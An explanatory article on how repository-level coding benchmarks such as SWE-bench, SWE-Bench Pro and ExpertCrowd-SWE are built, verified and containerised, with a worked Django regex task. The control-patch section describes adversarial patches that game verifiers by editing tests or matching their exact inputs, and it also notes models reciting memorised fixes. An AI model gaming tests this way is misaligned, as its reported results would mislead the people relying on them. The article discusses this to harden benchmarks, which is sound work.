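# Testing coding agents on whole repositories in containers: how the benchmarks are built and what their scores mean

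## What changes when an agent is tested on a repository instead of a function?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic check of whether each answer works. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models and track progress between releases. Until about 2023, most tasks required a model to write one self-contained function, which a program then ran through a handful of tests. Repository benchmarks instead start from an existing software project, often with thousands of files. An agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it act, works in an isolated copy of the project and chooses which files to edit. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests to check whether the change works.

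Testing agents on repositories instead of functions brought the tasks much closer to programmers' daily work. It also made scores depend on many things besides skill at writing code, including the tools around the model, the state of the installed packages and the tests' original purpose.

### HumanEval: one function at a time

The standard example of the older format is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, together with Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code. They wrote the problems by hand because the public code in the training data already contained solutions to problems from many other sources.

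For each problem the model receives a function's signature (its name and arguments) and its docstring, a comment describing what the function should do. An easy example is `incr_list`, whose docstring specifies a list "with elements incremented by 1" and shows `[1, 2, 3]` becoming `[2, 3, 4]`. The model continues the text, and sampling stops when it begins something new, such as a second function. A program then runs the result against unit tests, which are short checks of single behaviours, with an average of 7.7 per problem. The model cannot see the tests, run its code, look anything up or try again after a failure.

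Grading by execution was a real improvement. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from their model often scored higher on similarity than right ones. Their own measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it they draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute

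pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With five samples of which one is correct, pass@2 comes to 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The more obvious route, plugging the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)², gives 0.36, and that formula is too low on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at one sample each and 70.2% at a hundred. GPT-3, without the extra training on code, solved none.

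Three years later such tasks were no longer hard for good systems. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested the same agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, on short debugging problems and on whole repositories. The agent repaired 87.7% of the Python functions in HumanEvalFix, a debugging version of HumanEval, but resolved only 12.5% of the repository tasks. People still build function-level suites. *CodeEval* (2026), for example, labels function- and class-sized problems by topic and by three levels of complexity, which helps show what kind of problem a model gets wrong. But the format is outdated as a test of agents, because it gives them no surrounding code to search or break.

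### SWE-bench: an issue and a codebase

The repository tasks in that comparison came from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built 2,294 tasks from changes that developers had already merged into twelve open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent an issue and the whole codebase instead of a docstring and an empty function body. The issue is a bug report or feature request that a user filed, and it averages 195 words. The codebase is provided at its base commit, the recorded state of the project just before developers made the change, and it averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

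The developers' own change serves as the reference solution, known as the gold patch. (A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.) The average gold patch adds or removes 33 lines, in 1.7 files. Two groups of tests decide the outcome:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the base commit and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that the problem has gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the change has not damaged something else.

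A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a partial fix gets no credit. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

The 2023 experiments did not use an agent. The codebases were far too long for the models of the time, so a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its whole patch in one go. When the context was limited to 27,000 tokens (word fragments), the search missed every file in the gold patch for almost half of the tasks. Many patches were also malformed. Claude 2, the best model in these experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the code.

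Agents got around both obstacles. In SWE-agent, the model writes a short thought and one command, then sees the command's output before writing the next. It can search file names and contents, open a file in a window of 100 lines, replace a range of lines, or run ordinary Linux commands, including the project's tests. The edits go straight into the files, so the model no longer has to write a patch itself. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when a task reached the cap. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of SWE-bench this way, compared with 1.31% with one-shot patches. The average cost of a resolved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

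The software that runs this loop is the harness. It gives the model its tools, executes the commands and controls how much earlier output stays in the model's context. Many people, including Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, call it a scaffold. SWE-bench's documentation also uses "harness" for the program that runs the tests at the end. "Verifier" is a clearer name for whatever decides whether a solution counts. SWE-bench's verifier consists only of tests, but other benchmarks may use a rubric, a second program or some mixture.

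Both the agent and the tests need a machine that can run the project. The first version of SWE-bench used conda, a tool that installs a chosen set of packages without changing the rest of the computer, but results varied with the platform and users' settings. The maintainers switched to containers for this reason, according to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024). A container is an isolated environment with its own file system. It is created from an image, a stored copy of the code, its dependencies and the necessary tools, so every run begins in the same state. Chen and colleagues had already used containers for HumanEval, but to protect the host computer from untrusted programs. In a repository task, the agent also works inside the container.

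The maintainers used the new images to run an oracle check, which tests each task's gold patch (the developers' own fix) with the verifier. The gold patch passed on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks and did not pass reliably on the other five.

SWE-bench Verified, a smaller edition, followed in August 2024. Professional developers screened part of the original set for clear instructions and fair tests, leaving 500 tasks (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of flawed tests and because models had seen solutions in training.

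### One task from instruction to score

The task `django__django-11099` is in both editions and is small enough to follow from beginning to end. It comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a regular expression, a compact pattern for text:

```
^[\w.@+-]+$
```

The pattern should accept only usernames made up of one or more letters, digits, underscores or the characters `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. But in Python the end anchor `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username such as "joe" followed by a line break gets through. Grosse reported this to the Django project in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, whose anchors match only at the very beginning and end of the text. He named the two classes that needed the change, one for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode.

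The agent receives the text of that report and a container with Django at the base commit. It does not receive the gold patch, the tests that came with it or the later discussion among the developers. Django's older tests are part of the repository, so the agent is free to read and run those. An efficient run might need only these commands:

```
grep -rn "UsernameValidator" django/contrib/auth
cat django/contrib/auth/validators.py
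python -c "import re; print(bool(re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', 'joe\n')))"
sed -i 's/]+\$/]+\\Z/' django/contrib/auth/validators.py
python tests/runtests.py auth_tests.test_validators
git diff
```

They find the two classes, print the file and confirm that the old pattern accepts the bad username. They then replace the end anchor in both places, run the existing validator tests and display the patch.

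Real runs are messier. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had a language model summarise the logs of two agents on this task. One agent began by looking in a directory that does not exist, then found the right file and changed both patterns. It wrote two test scripts that crashed because Django's settings were missing, and a third that tested the patterns on their own and worked. It never ran Django's own tests, and it left all three scripts in the repository. The log of this two-line fix is 98,806 characters long. The other agent compared the old and new patterns, made the same edit and ran the 494 tests for Django's login system, which all passed. This is good evidence that the edit broke nothing, but weaker evidence that it fixed the bug, since the older tests had presumably passed with the bug in place.

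To grade an agent's patch, the evaluation program restores a clean copy of the repository at the base commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the test files that the developers' change had touched. The copy of *test_validators.py* that Debian packages with Django 4.2 shows what those tests look like. `test_ascii_validator` and `test_unicode_validator` each go through a list of good usernames and a list of bad ones, and each bad list ends with a name that has a trailing newline. At the base commit the validators accept that name, so both tests fail. Both pass once the anchor is corrected, so they are almost certainly the fail-to-pass tests for this task. Other tests in the file, such as a check that Django rejects short passwords, pass with or without the fix. An agent that repaired only the ASCII class would leave `test_unicode_validator` failing and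 score zero, as would an agent that changed nothing.

The gold patch differs slightly from Grosse's proposal. It changes `$` to `\Z` in both classes but keeps `^` at the front, after a developer confirmed on the ticket that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting. Both agents in Johnson and Helm used `\A`. A text comparison would have counted that as a difference, whereas tests of behaviour give the same results for these patches, which is correct here.

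The same tests would miss some real mistakes. None of the good usernames in Debian's copy contains an `@`. A patch that corrected the anchor but also dropped `@` from the permitted characters would pass every test in the file, even though it would stop new users from registering an email address as their username. Other tests in Django might catch the error, but Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original change touched.

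This task is at the easy end of the benchmark because the fix replaces only two lines in one file and the issue nearly states the answer. Harder tasks are graded the same way.

### Where a repository score can mislead

A verifier can reject a solution that does what the instruction asks (a false rejection) or pass one that is wrong or incomplete (a false acceptance), like the patch without the `@`. HumanEval was open to both errors, but its tests for each problem were written to grade that one function. Developers originally wrote the tests in a repository benchmark to protect a particular change, in a project whose conventions they knew. The other differences between the formats add further risks.

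| | Function format (HumanEval) | Repository format (SWE-bench) | New way for a score to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context supplied | Signature and docstring | An issue and a full codebase, both public | Contamination: the model saw the project and its fix in training and recalls the answer |
| Freedom of action | Write one function | Search, edit any file, run commands | Solution leak: the agent finds the answer in the container or over the network |
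| Length of a run | One continuous piece of text | Many rounds of commands and output | The harness, or a cap on time or money, decides the result |
| What must be installed | Python and a sandbox | The project, its dependencies at the right versions and its test tools | A faulty or changed environment fails a correct patch |
| What the tests were written for | Grading this function | Protecting the developers' own change | False rejection of a different but correct fix; false acceptance of damage that no test covers |
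| Cost | Low enough for 200 samples per problem | Can exceed $2,000 for one pass through a benchmark | Few repeat runs, so luck can look like a difference in ability |

The django-11099 task itself illustrates the first row: OpenAI got one model to recite the fix from little more than the task's identifier.

The harness can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 more self-contained tasks, with an early retrieval set-up, and 28.3% with an agent system called CodeR. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the harness. The SWE-bench maintainers now also publish a ranking in which every model uses the same minimal harness, with a command line and no special tools. They warn against comparing results across the harness's first and second major versions, because models issue commands differently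 in the two.

Installation affects which tasks get counted. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* recommends at least 120 gigabytes of free disk space, and storing all the container images takes about 2,000 gigabytes. The research group Epoch AI reports its own runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, using the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its machines. The 16 missing tasks are 3.2% of the benchmark. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name can therefore cover slightly different tasks, and a lead of a point or two may disappear when both agents are compared on the same ones.

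The computation needed for repository tasks limits how often anyone repeats a measurement. Taking two hundred samples for each of HumanEval's 164 problems means generating 32,800 short programs. Johnson and Helm write that a single repository task routinely consumes hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each attempt also needs its own container. Most repository scores are therefore pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and they often rest on very few attempts. For example, when OpenAI compared harnesses for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it ran each one once. Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on SWE-bench Lite and found that the overall score changed little between runs, but which tasks the agent solved changed considerably.

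## Where do the tasks come from?

For the Django username task, a user and the project's developers had already written the instruction, the reference solution and the tests as part of their own work. For other suites, benchmark makers rewrite the instruction, plant a new bug, pay engineers to invent a change, or remove the codebase and ask the agent to write the whole program. Each method makes some kinds of work easy to collect and excludes others, so it partly determines what a score measures.

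### Mining merged pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for others to review and merge. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a pull request often names the issue it is meant to close. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by filtering pull requests. They started with the 100 most downloaded Python packages and chose twelve projects, which had 93,139 pull requests in total.

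A pull request became a candidate if it met three conditions:

1. The developers had merged it.
2. Its title, description or commit messages linked it to an issue, with a phrase such as "fixes #24".
3. It edited at least one file with a word such as "test" in its path.

That left 11,407 candidates. A script split each change by file path, so that edits to test files became the hidden tests and everything else became the gold patch. The text of the linked issue became the instruction.

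For the last filter, Jimenez and colleagues ran the code. They installed each candidate's project at the base commit, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. They kept the candidate only if every step worked and it had at least one fail-to-pass test. They also discarded candidates whose first run ended in certain naming errors, which suggest that the tests call a function the developers invented as part of the solution. An agent could not guess that function's name from the issue. The final 2,294 tasks are about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

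This process yielded far more tasks from some projects than from others. Django supplied 850 and SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, supplied 386. Together they make up 54% of the benchmark, so a SWE-bench score depends heavily on how well an agent handles these two codebases. Only 11 of the 2,434 pull requests from the web framework Flask became tasks.

The filters favour popular projects whose developers link their changes to issues and write tests for them. They exclude work that does not make a failing test pass. Refactoring, for example, reorganises code without changing what it does, so the same tests should pass before and after. The filters also exclude documentation and most visual design for similar reasons. The remaining tasks are mostly small repairs. *One to More, More to One* (2026) classifies 87.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes and 86.2% as changes to a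 single file.

Mining on a larger scale runs into the same bottlenecks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) starts from 29.5 million pull requests in 145,000 repositories and covers 20 languages. Requiring tests removes a large fraction of the pull requests, and requiring a linked issue then shrinks the pool almost tenfold. Its pipeline can avoid the second requirement by generating an instruction from the pull request's description and patch. This makes many more changes usable, but because the instruction is partly based on the solution, it may reveal more than a user's bug report would. Repositories are often filtered by popularity too. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which collects only recent issues, began with 8,577 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and cut them to 3,316 with further thresholds for activity and forks.

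Jimenez and colleagues did not publish a cost per task. Much of their manual work went into finding a Python version, a set of packages and a command that together would install each release version of each project.

### Screening the mined tasks by hand

Even when a test fails before the gold patch and passes after it, the issue may not tell a reader what to change. In the task `scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520`, a user pointed out that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see.

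OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to find such tasks. Three of them separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on how much necessary detail its instructions lacked, and again on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report other problems. OpenAI used the worst of the three scores, so one reviewer's 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their instructions and 61.1% for their tests. In total, 68.3% failed the screen, which left about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these, keeping as many as it could of those expected to take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

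The strict screening rule probably removed many tasks that no agent could fairly pass. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which would not have happened if the screen had simply shifted the benchmark towards easier tasks.

The filtering also made the benchmark easier. Reviewers expected about 375 of the 1,699 tasks (22%) to take longer than an hour, and the final set of 500 contains 45 of these. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as possible, so only about one in eight seems to have passed review, compared with more than a third of the shorter tasks. Larger changes presumably have more tests and more unstated decisions in which reviewers can find faults. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the final 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes.

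OpenAI did not publish what the screening cost. The numbers work out to 5,097 separate reviews, or about ten for every task in the final set. The reviews still missed some problems, which OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark again in 2026.

### Rewriting the instruction

For SWE-bench Pro, the data company Scale AI repaired vague instructions instead of discarding the tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the newer one resolves a problem. The older commit is the starting point, and the newer one supplies the gold patch and the tests. People then wrote the instructions from material the developers had left, including commit messages, issues and pull requests, so a change could become a task even without a well-written issue.

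The instruction has up to three parts. A problem statement describes what is wrong or missing. A list of requirements adds details that the tests check. An interface section specifies the names of any new code that the tests call by name. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a source of book data in Open Library, an online catalogue. Its requirements include a function called `stage_from_google_books` and a log warning whenever Google returns more than one match for a book. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant to the instruction or too broad.

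The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps it private so that it can later check whether models have become tuned to the public tasks.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups. Scale AI publishes scores but not the code.

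The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, though companies can still download it.

The benchmark excludes very small edits and was designed to have 50 to 100 tasks per repository, so that no project dominates as Django does in SWE-bench. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. *One to More, More to One* classifies 47.3% of the tasks as bug fixes and 59.2% as changes across modules. Few or none of the tasks are in Java, C++ or Rust.

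The added text makes a large difference to scores. With all three parts, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, they solved 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent does not know which names and behaviours they expect. This probably explains much of the drop, but the experiment cannot separate it from other ways the added text helps. The requirements for the Open Library task, for example, also name the files to edit and divide the work into steps, which would help an agent even if the tests accepted every valid solution. The benchmark mostly measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the ability to resolve ambiguity.

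*SWE-Bench Pro* does not report how many commit pairs it rejected or what each task cost. Professional engineers built the environments and people wrote and checked the instructions, so the tasks were probably expensive. Some tasks still had errors, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks.

### Planting bugs

Mining produces tasks only as fast as developers make suitable changes, but programs can create bugs much faster. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order of construction. It first sets up a working environment for a project's latest version, then damages the code in hundreds of ways and keeps each version that breaks a test.

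An agent installed each project and ran its tests. A person checked the agent's commands and confirmed that more than 80% of the tests passed. Yang and colleagues then created bugs by five methods. They kept a bug if it made at least one passing test fail and the test run took no more than two minutes.

| How the bug is made | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
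| A language model inserts a mistake into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| A program alters the code by rule, e.g. by removing a loop or changing an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| A program combines several bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |
| A model rewrites a function from its name and description alone | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| A model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |

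A model then writes an issue using the patch that introduced the bug, the source code of one failing test and the test output. The method produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. The $1,360 covers issue texts for only about 10,000 of the tasks. A task with its issue costs roughly five cents, far less than with any method that needs a person to read each task.

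SWE-smith is mainly for training, and there is good evidence that it works for that purpose. After training on 5,016 successful runs, a model with 32 billion parameters resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from about 7%. The method is weaker as a test of ability. It selects bugs that existing tests already detect, and the median bug involves five lines. The tasks require no new features or design decisions, because the correct answer is usually to restore the original code. That code is also public, so a model may remember it. Yang and colleagues compared difficulty using a model trained on human ratings, which rated their tasks slightly harder than SWE-bench's. But that model matched the human label only about three times in four, and a difficulty rating cannot show that a planted bug resembles one a developer would make. Newer methods try to narrow this gap between planted and real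 bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), for example, learns from real historical fixes to synthesise new tasks.

### Paying engineers to write new tasks

Several 2026 benchmarks returned to hand-written problems, as in HumanEval, but for whole repositories. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them: DeepSWE, with 113 tasks written from scratch, and FrontierCode, whose tasks come from the projects' own maintainers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark from the freelance network Toptal, with 100 tasks in 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages, and documents its construction in unusual detail.

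Task writers worked on codebases they knew well. For each task, they first wrote a draft that named an exact commit, gave the instruction as a work ticket and explained how to grade the result. A reviewer had to approve the draft before anyone built the task. Writers could not reuse a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and they could not use AI for the idea or the reference solution. A task could be difficult because the agent had to combine several modules or discover the project's unwritten conventions, but not because it depended on facts that appear nowhere in the repository.

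The median resulting ticket has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines in four or five files. SWE-bench's issues are slightly longer on average, but its solutions are far smaller.

Scoring allows partial credit. The verifier for a typical task has ten criteria, most of them automatic checks of behaviour, with weights that add up to 1. If a run scores cᵢ on criterion i, which has weight wᵢ, its basic score is Σ wᵢcᵢ. Task authors can mark essential criteria as blockers, and a run that fails one cannot score above a fixed cap, such as 0.60. They can also add gates, which are conditions with no weight of their own, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. A run that fails a gate scores 0.

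### Calibrating a verifier with control patches

Writing a new verifier for every task creates a new opportunity for mistakes. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore test each verifier on solutions whose correct score they already know. Three of these checks are compulsory, and the container image does not build unless all three succeed:

1. The reference solution must score exactly 1 and meet every criterion.
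2. The untouched repository must score exactly 0 and fail every criterion.
3. An inert change, which only adds a comment, must also score 0 and fail every criterion.

The first check is the oracle check that SWE-bench's maintainers ran on their gold patches. The second would expose a verifier that gives credit for doing nothing. The third would expose one that gives credit for any edit, for example because it checks only that a certain file has changed.

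Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches, which are extra solutions written to test the verifier. Alternative solutions solve the problem differently from the reference and must pass. Lazy patches do little or nothing and must score low. Adversarial patches try to obtain credit dishonestly, by editing the tests, recognising the exact inputs that the verifier uses or switching off the feature under test, and they must fail. The Django username task is not part of this benchmark, but it shows what a full set of checks could look like:

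| Version of the code | Required result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: change `$` to `\Z` in both classes | 1 | The task is impossible to pass |
| Untouched repository | 0 | Credit for doing nothing |
| Inert: add a comment to the file | 0 | Credit for any edit |
| Alternative: use `\A` and `\Z` in both classes | Pass | False rejection |
| Lazy: correct only the ASCII class | Low score | Too much credit for part of the work |
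| Adversarial: reject only the exact bad usernames in the tests | Fail | False acceptance |

An author who also tried the patch that drops `@` would see it pass, and could add a username containing `@` to the tests before releasing the task.

Control patches cover only the mistakes that someone thought of, and many tasks lack at least one kind of patch. Of the 100 tasks, 35 have alternative solutions, 30 have adversarial patches and 42 have lazy ones. The 65 tasks without an alternative solution have no patch to test whether the verifier accepts a correct solution that differs from the author's. A senior engineer reviewed every task, but Vrdoljak and colleagues list an independent audit of the verifiers as future work.

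The compulsory checks require every criterion to fail on the untouched code, so an ordinary pass-to-pass test cannot be a criterion by itself. To protect existing behaviour, a task author must combine such a test with a new one in the same criterion, or make it a gate. Only 14 tasks have gates.

### Choosing tasks because models fail them

For ExpertCrowd-SWE's last filter, each task's author ran it five times with Claude Opus 5, and the team later chose the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current frontier models. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final set includes work by only 17. Vrdoljak and colleagues do not report how many finished tasks they left out or the cost per task.

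Choosing hard tasks makes it easier to tell strong models apart, as intended, but it also removes the ordinary work that agents already do well. Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 67.3% is therefore an average over difficult tasks, and we can infer little from it about how much of an engineer's normal week the model could handle.

Choosing tasks that models fail can also favour faulty tasks, since models fail those too. Vrdoljak and colleagues recognised this risk and told task authors to investigate any task that scored zero on all five trial runs. The reference check rules out tasks that nobody can pass, but not verifiers that accept only the task author's approach. On the hardest task, which adds an export format to a compiler called CirC, all seven models average between 2.3% and 2.7%. The scores alone don't show whether the task is very hard or its verifier is too narrow.

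### Building a program from an empty directory

All of these tasks begin with working software. Other suites give the agent a description and an empty directory, so it has to choose the structure, write every file and make the project install. This requires design work that issue-based tasks mostly lack. The verifier also has to work with code whose internal layout can't be known in advance, and each suite handles this differently.

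*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has 104 tasks, each based on an existing Python library of 300 to 120,000 lines that had recent activity and passed its own tests. Annotators read each library and wrote a specification of what it does, averaging about 18,800 tokens. The specification fixes the names and arguments of the public functions, but the agent decides how the code works inside. Because the library's original tests grade the result, the annotators checked the specification for omissions against a program-generated list of every function and class. Engineers then ran agents on the tasks and corrected the specification where it had caused a failure. This method takes many hours of skilled reading and favours well-tested libraries whose behaviour someone can describe completely. *NL2Repo-Bench* reports no cost per task.

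*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program instead of a long specification. The agent can run the program and read the user documentation, but file permissions prevent it from inspecting the program's contents. The agent must then reproduce the program's behavior with source code in any language. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), 107 of the originals are in Rust, 46 in Go and 45 in C or C++.

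An agent also wrote ProgramBench's tests. It explored each original program, recorded how it responded to different inputs and kept adding tests to reach lines of code that earlier ones missed. The pipeline discarded any test that the original did not pass consistently. It also discarded any test that a dummy program could pass, for much the same reason that ExpertCrowd-SWE requires an untouched repository to score 0. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. *SpecFirst* reports that they run 79.7% of the original code's lines on average.

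The original program defines the right answer, so an agent can run it to check what the tests expect. This also means that the original's bugs count as correct behaviour. The method suits programs that turn an input into a visible output, but leaves out graphical applications and libraries. Yang and colleagues do not report what a task cost to make, but the pipeline should be cheap to extend because it needs no existing test suite and little human writing.

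None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. Partial scores have since risen quickly. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests for the database tool Atlas, while one using the later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88%.

In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn existing projects into specifications and new tests. They rename the projects (the TOML parser tomli becomes "Tomlparse"), but a model may still recognise the design. A reference version must pass every test, and versions with deliberate defects or forbidden shortcuts must score zero. Tasks go through up to four rounds of correction, and the researchers then inspect each one for one to two hours. This inspection time is one of the few published figures for human time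 per task.

The first release has only 17 tasks, nine of them in Python. The first eleven come from well-known projects that models have very likely seen in training. Yang and colleagues chose these projects to find out whether agents could rebuild familiar software in full. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness solved 15 of the 17 tasks, but none of the 18 combinations of model and harness solved the one involving a set of navigation filters written in C.

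## How are the environments built and kept working?

Every task needs a container in which the project's own tests run. For mined tasks, this can mean getting old software to run, since some SWE-bench tasks date from 2015. Many of the packages the developers used have changed since then, and some are no longer available. Benchmark makers have to get each project running and keep it running for as long as people report scores on the benchmark.

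### Making an old commit run

A repository rarely lists everything it needs in one place. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, describe how the requirements emerge one at a time. Installing a package reveals that a compiler is missing, the compiler needs a system library, and the tests, once loaded, turn out to need a running service such as a database.

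Benchmark builders choose the language version first because it limits which packages will install. SWE-bench's settings, which Epoch AI reprints in an account of its own container images, specify Python 3.8 for versions 3.1 to 3.4 of the plotting library Matplotlib and Python 3.5 for versions 1.0 to 2.2. Old versions of Python come with old tools. An Epoch AI engineer tried to turn off the download cache in pip, Python's package installer, by setting an option to 1, as current documentation advises, but this crashed the old releases of pip in some images. Setting the option to 0 works in both old and new releases.

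The next step is to install the project's dependencies, the other packages it uses. A project usually lists a range of acceptable versions for each one. For example, `asgiref >= 3.3.2` accepts version 3.3.2 or any later one. Installing from this list today can bring in releases that did not exist when the developers wrote the code. To avoid this, the benchmark maker chooses versions that were available on the commit date. The installer uv has an option that ignores anything uploaded after a given date. The benchmark maker then pins the dependencies by recording the exact version of every package, including those that other packages require.

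Few suites do all this separately for each commit. SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks share 12 sets of dependencies. *FormulaCode* (2026) gives its agent ten build scripts that worked for other commits in the same repository, sorted by date, because requirements rarely change much between neighbouring commits. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) uses an agent to build full environments for at most ten pull requests per repository, then runs the rest in whichever of those environments has the nearest pull request number.

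Docker, a widely used container program, builds an image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The Dockerfile below condenses the files Epoch AI gives for another Django task, `django__django-13371`. It copies the conda installer and the repository from the local disk, while the originals download them.

```
# BASE: the operating system and tools that every task needs
FROM --platform=linux/x86_64 ubuntu:22.04
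RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git build-essential
COPY miniconda.sh /root/
RUN bash /root/miniconda.sh -b -p /opt/conda
ENV PATH=/opt/conda/envs/testbed/bin:/opt/conda/bin:$PATH

# ENVIRONMENT: a Python version of the right age, then the dependencies
RUN conda create -n testbed python=3.6 -y
COPY requirements.txt /root/
RUN python -m pip install -r /root/requirements.txt

# TASK: the code at the base commit, installed in editable form
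COPY django /testbed
WORKDIR /testbed
RUN git reset --hard 3a9f192b && git remote remove origin
RUN python -m pip install -e .
```

The line `RUN python -m pip install -r /root/requirements.txt` is the most likely to break later. The requirements file contains version ranges for packages such as `asgiref`, so each rebuild may install different versions, and the build fails if a required release is no longer available. The old Python gives some protection because pip skips releases marked as requiring a newer Python, but not every package includes this information. Replacing each range with an exact version would fix most of the problem.

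Unpinned versions are a common weakness. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile. Only 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those images were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, distinguish three standards for a rebuild: the image is identical, the image is functionally equivalent (it contains the same components at the same versions), or the recipe merely still builds. A benchmark needs functional equivalence, because a changed library can affect a test, while a changed timestamp rarely does. The 2.7% figure is therefore less serious for benchmarks than it sounds.

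The three blocks in the Dockerfile match the three levels of images that SWE-bench uses: one base, about 60 environments according to SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide*, and one image per task. Docker stores the result of each instruction as a layer, and images that begin with the same layers share a single copy. When someone edits an instruction, Docker rebuilds only that layer and the ones after it. Putting stable steps first, as the agent in *daVinci-Env* (2026) does, therefore reduces rebuilding. Epoch AI moved the download of Django's history from the task level to the environment level, which cut the top layer of one image from 330 to 40 megabytes. With similar changes elsewhere, the 2,290 images it could build, out of 2,294, shrank from 684 to 67 gibibytes. Even before the changes, they took up far less than the 2,000 gigabytes given in SWE-bench's documentation.

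### Getting stable test results

A project's tests may not run even after the project installs. Someone has to find the command that starts them and write a parser, a small program that turns the log into a list of test names and outcomes. Without the names, the verifier cannot distinguish fail-to-pass tests from pass-to-pass tests.

Some suites turn off the network while the tests run. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) therefore requires its building agent to install everything during the build. For each thing the project might need, the agent must state whether it installed it, found it already present, judged it unnecessary, could not obtain it or could not tell.

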